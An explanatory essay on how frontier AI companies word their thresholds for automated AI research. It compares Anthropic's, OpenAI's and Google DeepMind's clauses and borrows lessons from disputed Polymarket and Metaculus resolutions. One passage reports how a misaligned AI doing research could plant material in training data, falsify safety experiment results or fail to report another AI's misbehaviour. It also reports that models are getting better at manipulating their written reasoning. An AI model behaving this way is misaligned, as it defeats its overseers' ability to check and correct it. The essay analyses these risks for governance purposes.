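# How to write thresholds for automated AI research that can be checked and enforced

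## What these thresholds are for

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. All three have published a frontier safety policy, a document in which the developer states which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Most such policies cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. About half also cover automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems. For each danger, the developer sets a threshold, a condition that triggers a stated duty once somebody finds that a model, or the company, has met it.

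Automated AI research differs from the other items on that list. The worry with weapons is what a malicious person could do with the model. Automated research is a worry even if nobody misuses the model, because it could affect the pace of AI development and the people who are supposed to be in charge of it.

### What the work consists of

An AI company makes a model by training it, which means running a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Most research and engineering there aims to get a better model out of that computation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two jobs, though they overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment,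 monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, make experiments run faster and collect data.

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into six phases (deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and then into more than sixty tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch complained that forecasters kept extrapolating whatever was easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small model is easy to turn into a test, but hardly any test covers coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success, which is also part of the job.

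AI took over the engineering first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff can give the company's model, Claude, a vaguely specified engineering problem and let it find the method, and Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It is much weaker at choosing which problems are worth the effort. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) similarly write code, troubleshoot and monitor training runs, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

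By September 2026 OpenAI believed it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

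AI can do most of the tasks in a project without making the whole project much faster. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would only be 2. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the parts that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people there cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

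### Why it worries people

The central idea is a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research that produces better AI, which can then do still more of it. The statistician I. J. Good described the end point in 1964 as an "intelligence explosion". In Toner and colleagues' version, AI at first makes researchers perhaps 20% more productive. Then it takes on harder tasks, and the gain over purely human research grows to ten, a hundred, and then a thousand times. Progress becomes so fast that even tasks that were hard to automate early on can be automated.

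That is one possible course, but the experts at the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* did not agree that it was the likely one. The loop could fizzle out if each further improvement takes so much more research that even automated researchers cannot keep up. The steps that automation does not speed up could also hold the loop to a manageable pace, as Amdahl's law describes. Or researchers could keep discovering new kinds of contribution that only people can make, and progress might then be very fast while people remain central to it.

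Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this, because each camp has a ready explanation for awkward facts. When models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see limited intelligence, while enthusiasts see poor software tooling that will soon be fixed. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics see the easy tasks running out, while enthusiasts see momentum. Workshop participants still broadly agreed that the explosive scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now. People writing thresholds therefore have to do so without knowing which theory is right.

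The second worry is that safety work and government action will fall behind capabilities that change too quickly, which could happen even without an explosion. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this adaptation lag. A safeguard that takes six months to build and test will be one generation late if a new generation of models arrives every six months, and two generations late if one arrives every three months. Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so AI development could accelerate a great deal with few signs visible to governments.

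Automating research also weakens human oversight. As AI does more of the research, people read less of it, and competition discourages them from slowing down to read more. This makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. More speculatively, an AI system with goals its developers did not intend (a misaligned system) would be well placed to protect those goals. According to Clymer and colleagues, it could, for example, plant material in the data that trains the next model, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when its job is to monitor another AI.

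OpenAI's chief scientist thinks part of this problem already exists. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI has mainly bet on checking its models by reading the reasoning they write before answering, and that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". One of the causes he gives is that the models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.

OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many safety experts are unpersuaded, because nothing guarantees that safety research will speed up as much as everything else. People who disagree about this can still set a threshold if they agree that at some level of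 automation the company should have more protection in place than it has today.

### The if-then commitment

These policies are built on if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay releasing or developing the model if they are not ready (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The capability named in advance is the tripwire. Carnegie's example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A developer may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it, and should not keep the model at all if it cannot store it that securely.

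People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can sign the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year expects real protections then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects only to pay for some tests. Because tests are imperfect, Carnegie also suggests a buffer, with the duty starting when tests show that the tripwire is near, before it has clearly been crossed.

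The idea spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine defined capability thresholds, and six included AI research or self-improvement among the dangers they covered. Eleven promised to secure their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

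The usual duties for automated AI research fall into three groups, which match the worries fairly well. The first is a written case, with evidence, that the risk from the company's own AI systems pursuing unintended goals is acceptably low. This addresses weakening oversight, but only as well as its argument holds up. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The second duty is stronger security, because anyone who steals a model that can do AI research also gets the means to improve it. The third and most burdensome is a halt to development, which directly provides more time.

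Some thresholds are meant only to help people communicate. Clymer and colleagues, for example, propose that AI agents are doing most of a company's research and engineering once giving them up would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and a rough definition is enough for that purpose. A threshold that may oblige a company to stop its most valuable project needs a more precise definition, because somebody will dispute the wording.

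### Why the obvious wording fails

An obvious condition is "AI substantially accelerates AI development." Suppose a company's models gained 10 points on a standard test in 2024 and 15 points in 2026. Between those dates, the company doubled its stock of chips, increased its research staff by a third, and let AI take over most of the coding. Its engineers now produce five times as much code and say they get about twice as much done. Has the company met the condition?

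Two honest reviewers read the same file and disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. One says it obviously has, because code output is up fivefold and the staff could not imagine going back to their old way of working. The other says it has not, because the models are improving only one and a half times as fast as before, and the new chips and new staff could account for that.

They differ first over what is getting faster. Code, experiments, a researcher's daily work and the models' capabilities can speed up by very different amounts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold to double the pace of a company's capability gains. The same company could therefore be described as moving "twice as fast" or "ten times as fast" at the same time, depending on what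 is measured.

They also differ over what to compare it with. The second reviewer used 2024. Another possible comparison is with a hypothetical 2026 in which the company had no AI to help it. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the company might have slowed down without AI, in which case AI has contributed more than the comparison with 2024 suggests. The reviewers also disagree about the cause, because chips, staff and AI all grew together. They would probably disagree about what "substantially" means too, though that is one of the smaller problems.

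The underlying confusion is between measuring a model and measuring an organization's progress. Carnegie's weapons tripwire concerns a model, whose abilities testers can examine directly. Anthropic also assessed a model in June 2026, when it found that Mythos 5 "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers" in AI research and development. METR's estimate in November concerned a company, with its staff, chips and working habits. Both findings can be right, because an engineer can work much faster with an assistant who is less capable than she is. A brilliant model, meanwhile, may add little at a company that has no spare computing power for its experiments. Testing a model on its own therefore cannot establish that a company has sped up, and evidence of a speedup does not prove that any model can replace the company's researchers.

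This kind of disagreement has already happened over a real threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap was narrow, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

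The later, larger assessment did not end the argument. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already met it. Lorica reports that the estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Its opening summary omitted METR's restriction to well-defined tasks, so a reader could easily take the finding to be broader than it was.

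### Four demands on a threshold

A condition that can carry a serious duty has to be measurable, attributable to AI, detectable in time, and binding on someone.

A threshold is measurable if its text specifies the quantity, the comparison and the evidence, so that two people who want different answers would still get the same one. They also need to see the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

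"Attributable to AI" means that the condition separates a speed-up caused by AI from one caused by spending. This matters most for the feedback loop, because progress that comes from better AI may lead to further progress on its own, while a company that speeds up by spending more has to keep spending. It matters less for adaptation lag, because a government with half the time to respond is equally short of time whether AI agents or a new data centre caused the speed-up. A drafter who is mainly worried about time might reasonably relax this requirement.

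Crossing a threshold is hard to detect in time because the most direct evidence tends to come last. An unusually fast year of progress can't be recognized until much of the year has gone. Thresholds need to give early warning because the duties they trigger are slow to carry out. Clymer and colleagues, for example, think that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. Tests of what models can do give earlier warning, but they are less direct evidence, since, as Toner and colleagues point out, benchmarks do not reflect real working conditions.

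A threshold is binding if an identifiable party has to declare it crossed and an identifiable party then has to act. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and "who adjudicates". A company that adjudicates its own threshold has an obvious reason to find that it is just short of crossing it. A joint statement reprinted in the newsletter Import AI, and backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, described the pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Pachocki proposes turning the voluntary policies into mandatory safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

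## What the existing thresholds say, clause by clause

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use two kinds of test for automated AI research. One measures ability, usually whether an AI system could replace researchers. The other measures pace, or how quickly the company's models are improving. A company can cross the pace threshold even if its best model could not yet replace any researchers. Most of the recent arguments have been about pace.

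Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, puts both tests into one threshold. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if it determines that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research.

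OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

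The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies once people have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies once a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

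| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Size of change | Duration | Cause required | Who decides | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, ability | Share of research work models could do | All current research staff | Full replacement, at up to 5 times the cost | None | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company safety plan, outside review; delay only in some competitive situations |
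| Anthropic 3.4, pace | Progress in aggregate capabilities | Expected pace without AI, and fastest sustained pace seen without it | Double both | None | Plausibly automation, to a substantial degree | As above | As above |
| OpenAI High | Model's impact on researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | One strong mid-career engineer each | None | The model | Company leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | High-standard security |
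| OpenAI Critical, ability | Skill of a research agent | Human scientists | "Superhuman" | None | None | As above | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified |
| OpenAI Critical, pace | Time per model generation | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time | "Several months" | The model | As above | As above |
| Google acceleration | Rate of AI progress | Historical rates | "Substantially" faster | None | Use of the model | Internal governance councils | Stronger security, safety case |
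| Google automation | Share of a team's work a model can do | Any Google team improving AI | All of it, at comparable cost | None | None | As above | Still stronger security, safety case |

Every decision-maker in the table is internal to the company, and none of the definitions specifies an index or benchmark for measuring progress. Of the three companies, only OpenAI lists a halt to development as the straightforward consequence of crossing a threshold, and it ties the halt to the condition that is hardest to meet.

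In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which shows how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sorts risks into cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, so a company could apparently double its pace of research without entering any of the listed categories. OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation at that point. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite of its safety rules, but the April 2025 wording stands until a new text replaces it.

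### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It reached the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with growth in how efficiently the algorithms use it.

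AI R&D-4 refers to a job that people at Anthropic know well, so they could at least picture what crossing the threshold would look like. But the job changes as models take over parts of it. If Claude takes over the coding, Anthropic will hire junior researchers for something else, and the model then has to automate that too before it has "fully" automated the work. AI R&D-5 had no number in it.

The 2025 policy had two useful features that the current one lacks. First, Anthropic treated a model as below both thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. One test that was fairly easy to run could therefore clear a model, for as long as models kept failing it. Second, the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

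In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a single threshold, which applied if the company determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This quantified "dramatic" and specified the baseline period. But if progress was faster in 2024 than in 2018, the threshold depends a good deal on which two years one picks. "Progress" was also ambiguous, since it could refer to the models' capabilities or to the researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of capability gains takes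 a tenfold speed-up of researchers, so the two readings set very different thresholds.

Version 3.0 also left out the lower threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. Under the 2025 rule, a company that was unsure whether it had crossed the threshold was treated as having crossed it. The 2026 rule shifted the burden of proof by counting the threshold as met only once Anthropic determines that it is, so a company that is unsure has not crossed it.

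The duties changed at least as much as the wording. In 2025 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0 it has listed its own plans next to more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, regular tests of Claude's alignment, and complete logs of critical development work. AI would search these logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, without waiting for the threshold to be reached.

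Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It may pause in other cases but does not promise to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

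Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) settled the question about productivity. The pace test now concerned aggregate AI capabilities, and a footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective" computing power grows 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives growth of 81 times (9 × 9), not 18. The footnote adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

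Anthropic announced this as a minor clarification, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog. Two of them, the changes to the subject of the test and to its baseline, are more than minor.

Version 3.1 changed the threshold from what a single model could do to how fast the company's models are improving. It also replaced a baseline tied to specific dates with a hypothetical one, the pace Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe that pace, so someone has to estimate it. Version 3.1 also added another way to meet the threshold, replacing the entire research staff, which is a far higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher.

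The hypothetical baseline soon caused a problem. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index. Good ideas then get scarcer, and the pace would drop to 5 points without AI, but AI does enough of the research to keep it at 10. Progress is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, so the company has arguably crossed the threshold under version 3.1, even though its progress hasn't sped up.

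Anthropic decided in July that this should not count. Its reasoning was that if other factors keep slowing progress down as fast as AI speeds it up, one would expect the trend to continue, and the threshold is there to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Version 3.4 therefore adds a second baseline, the fastest pace the company has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In symbols, if P is the pace observed or expected, N the estimated pace without AI, and F that fastest observed pace, the company has to find that

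P ≥ 2 × max(N, F).

Anthropic also tightened the last clause. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, and now this has to seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. They suit worries about an explosive feedback loop and adaptation lag, since a steady pace gives governments no less time than before. They do less for human oversight, because in the example AI is responsible for half of the company's progress and people may have stopped reading much of the research, yet the pace test is still not met.

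The second baseline also depends on a judgement about when AI began to contribute significantly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in its August risk report that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If so, the fast pace of 2025 may belong in F, which would raise the threshold for later years. If AI was already helping a lot in 2025, F comes from an earlier and presumably slower period.

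### What OpenAI's two levels leave open

OpenAI's High level compares a model's help to giving every researcher a good engineer in 2024, but doesn't specify how much progress should result. OpenAI never did this, so there is no record of the effect. At a company short of computing power, a thousand extra engineers might achieve very little, and a model that also achieved very little could then be "equivalent" to them. A reviewer could avoid this problem by checking whether researchers can give the model any task they would have given a good engineer. The wording allows reviewers to judge a model by either the tasks it can take on or the progress that results.

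At the High threshold, OpenAI lists only security controls for self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, which is how a company would use an automated researcher.

The heading of OpenAI's Critical threshold is "fully automated AI R&D", but one of its two definitions, the one based on pace, does not require full automation. A model could in principle cause a fivefold speed-up while people still chose the experiments. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would go through roughly three generations before the condition was met, and if it means six months, six or seven.

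*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly objects that OpenAI has defined neither a generational improvement nor a way to compare progress across releases. The criticism is fair because OpenAI chooses its own model names and release dates. Counting releases is therefore not enough, and somebody has to judge whether a new model is as big a step as o3 was.

These are the main expressions that the companies leave without a working definition:

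- Anthropic: "aggregate capabilities", "significant AI contributions", "model generations", "expect", "plausible", "substantially attributable"
- OpenAI High: "impact", "equivalent", "highly performant"
- OpenAI Critical: "superhuman", "generational", "equivalent progress", "sustainably", "several months"
- Google DeepMind: "substantially", "historical rates"

Some of these terms would be easy to fix. "Several months" needs only a number, and "expect" needs a date and a probability. "Aggregate capabilities" and "equivalent progress" are harder because they require people to agree on an index. "Substantially attributable" requires a method for separating the effect of AI from that of chips and staff.

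### One company, several verdicts

The company whose models gained 10 points in 2024 and 15 in 2026 shows how much the wording matters. Suppose its models also gained an average of 7 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and 10 points a year over the last three generations before AI began to help, and that its staff think they would have gained 7 points in 2026 without AI.

| Text | Points a year needed | Verdict at 15 points |
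|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0, counting two average years | 14 | Crossed |
| Anthropic 3.0, counting two years like 2024 | 20 | Not crossed |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 14 | Crossed |
| Anthropic 3.4, observed pace | 20 | Not crossed |
| OpenAI Critical, pace | 50 | Not crossed |

The verdicts for version 3.0 assume that the company credits its model with the whole gain, and those for versions 3.1 and 3.4 assume that the remaining clauses are met. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, so it is unclear whether an increase from 10 to 15 points would count as substantial.

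Now suppose the company forecasts a gain of 22 points for 2027. Under version 3.4, it can declare the threshold crossed today, even though no measurement has changed, because it only has to "expect" the gain. A more cautious forecaster at the same company who expected 18 points would not declare it crossed. The engineers, who say they get about twice as much done, might reasonably conclude that the company has reached OpenAI's High level.

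### The latest determinations

Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels, including the two for AI research. That report is now a year old, and Google has released several models since.

OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex placed the model below High for self-improvement. OpenAI has since concluded that it has an automated research intern. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but a company can run many copies of it, so its impact might still reach High. For a later model, GPT-5.5, *OpenAI's red line* notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has gone further and announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. A company can reach this weaker finding sooner than it can determine that a model has crossed the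 threshold.

Anthropic has most recently determined that it has crossed the threshold. The public version of its August report denied a doubling, but according to Brinsa, the private version called one "plausible". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR later estimated a doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

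On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain, and wrote that the model does not seem close to replacing its research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

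Version 3.4 requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as a model that crosses the threshold. The company has now crossed the threshold because of models it has not yet named, while its newest released model has not crossed it. Read literally, the review requirement may therefore not apply to any model. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead is broader, because it also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop".

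On 19 November, the Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

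## What disputed rulings on forecasting platforms teach about wording

Forecasting platforms have far more practice than AI companies at settling loosely worded conditions. Their users predict whether something will happen by a certain date, often with money at stake, and somebody later has to decide whether it did. Anyone about to lose has reason to read the rules closely, so the platforms have built up a long public record of wording that failed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading in disputed events on Polymarket alone at $972 million.

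### How the platforms settle a question

A forecasting question usually comes with a deadline, a named source such as a leaderboard, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding the answer. The four best-known platforms differ mainly in who applies these rules.

Metaculus scores forecasters on accuracy. Its *Question Writing* advises question writers to make the title match the conditions and to leave the boring details to the fine print. Under its competition rules, Metaculus decides every resolution at its "sole discretion", and it can annul a question or declare it ambiguous.

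On Manifold, which mostly uses play money, anyone can create a market, and the creator normally resolves it. A creator who cannot decide may cancel the market as "N/A" or resolve it to a percentage. Cancelling is unpopular, and in the discussion under *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, users argue that traders should ask about unclear wording before they bet rather than claim it was ambiguous after they lose.

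Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of roughly 15%. Kalshi settles its own markets, and unhappy traders can complain to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator. On Polymarket's international site, a user puts up a bond and proposes an outcome, and other users have two hours to challenge it, according to NexusFi. If the dispute reaches the final stage, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the answer. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and voters may have bet on the question themselves.

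### Undefined words and missing dates

In 2025 Polymarket users traded $242 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. The market would resolve to Yes if photographs or video showed him in one between 22 May and 30 June, according to "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules did not define "suit". In late June he went to a NATO summit wearing what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt.

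The Yes side could cite a New York Post headline, quoted in Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, that called the outfit a suit. An official Polymarket account had also called it one. The No side relied on a decision in May, when UMA voters ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. "Clearly nothing has changed", one of them argued, as DL News reported. Users first proposed Yes, but the outcome flipped to No after nine days of challenges. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, No received 93.25% of the final vote.

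The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found that more than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the market should have closed. By then everyone had seen the photographs, so people were betting on how the voters would interpret the word "suit". Polymarket had a borderline case from May, weeks before the deadline. Adding one sentence to say whether an outfit like that one counted as a suit would have settled the matter.

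The more ordinary word "performed" caused the same trouble at the Super Bowl in February 2026, when the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the halftime show but may not have sung. Fortune (2026) reported that traders had put $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on who would perform and more than $10 million into a Polymarket contract. Kalshi called the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's contract resolved to Yes. A Yes holder on Kalshi complained to the regulator and asked for $3,700.

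Listing the borderline cases in advance and ruling on each is more useful than adding a dictionary definition, which would not have helped much here because everyone involved knew what "perform" means. Anthropic's pace test, for example, refers to the fastest progress seen over three "model generations". A drafter could add that a newly trained base model counts as a generation even if the company never releases it, and that further training of an old one does not count. The opposite choice might be just as reasonable, but someone has to choose before anybody needs a particular answer.

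Dates need the same care. Another Polymarket question was whether MicroStrategy (now called Strategy), which holds a great deal of bitcoin, would sell any "by May 31, 2026". It sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June, so the answer depended on whether the deadline applied to the sale or to its disclosure. Users challenged two proposals to resolve the question as No, which sent it to a token vote. Yes was trading at 12 cents when The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) described the case. The rules needed a line such as "the date of the sale counts, provided the company discloses it by 30 June."

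OpenAI's Critical level leaves unclear when a generation of models ends. It could be when training stops, when safety testing is finished or when the model is released to the public. These dates can be months apart, and outsiders normally see only the last one. The threshold should specify which date counts and set a deadline for disclosing it.

### Sources that disappear or change

Since well before ChatGPT, Metaculus has run a question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass four tests: a set of language puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. The standard for the Turing test is that of the Loebner Prize silver medal, an award in a real contest.

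The Loebner Prize contest was last held in 2019, in a very different format, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*. Metaculus' narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on the prize itself, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous in March 2025. The broader question remained usable because it also accepts a test equivalent to the silver prize, but people can now dispute what counts as equivalent. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports the view of Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that GPT-4.5 has passed an equivalent test and only the Atari game is left. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* treats the Turing test as the hardest of the broader question's four requirements, because the judges are trying to expose the machine. In July 2026 the broader question was still open, with about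 1,800 forecasters and 682 comments on Metaculus.

Copying the contest's format into the question could have avoided this: how many judges there are, how long each conversation lasts, what the judges know and how many of them the machine has to fool. The definition would then have remained usable even if the contest closed.

Polymarket's questions about the best AI model show that a drafter can deal with a changing source by specifying which version of its score counts. The questions use Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The site can adjust its scores for style, so that a model gains less from long or heavily formatted answers, and which company ranks first may depend on whether the adjustment is on. The rules for October 2025, as Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces them, used the score without the adjustment. By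 December, the site applied the adjustment by default, and Polymarket also had a market that used the adjusted score.

For June 2026 there were again two markets. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* has the setting off and specifies the column, the hour of the check and how to break ties (by score, then unrounded score, then alphabetical order). The rules of the other, Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, also cover a leaderboard that is offline at noon (wait until it returns) or permanently gone (use another source), though the last provision is weak because it doesn't name the other source. Still, these rules leave very little to dispute for a trader who disagrees about which model is "best".

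Anthropic's term "aggregate capabilities" needs at least as much detail. A workable clause would name one index, the version published on a given date and the settings. It would also say what happens when the index's maintainers revise it, which they will have to do once models reach the maximum score on the old tests. For instance, the company could keep using the old version until someone outside the company has scored the last ten models on both versions, so that nobody mistakes a change in the index's scale for a change in the pace of progress.

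### The letter and the spirit

Making a question more precise can make it miss what the person asking cares about. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking about the country's future score in the *Freedom in the World* report. Anyone can look up the score, but it could fall a long way without the country collapsing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question with this problem "misaligned", even if its wording is perfectly clear.

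Traders faced this problem over the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the contest's coordinators had graded and certified its model's answers. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), three former medallists had graded OpenAI's. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* called both medals unofficial.

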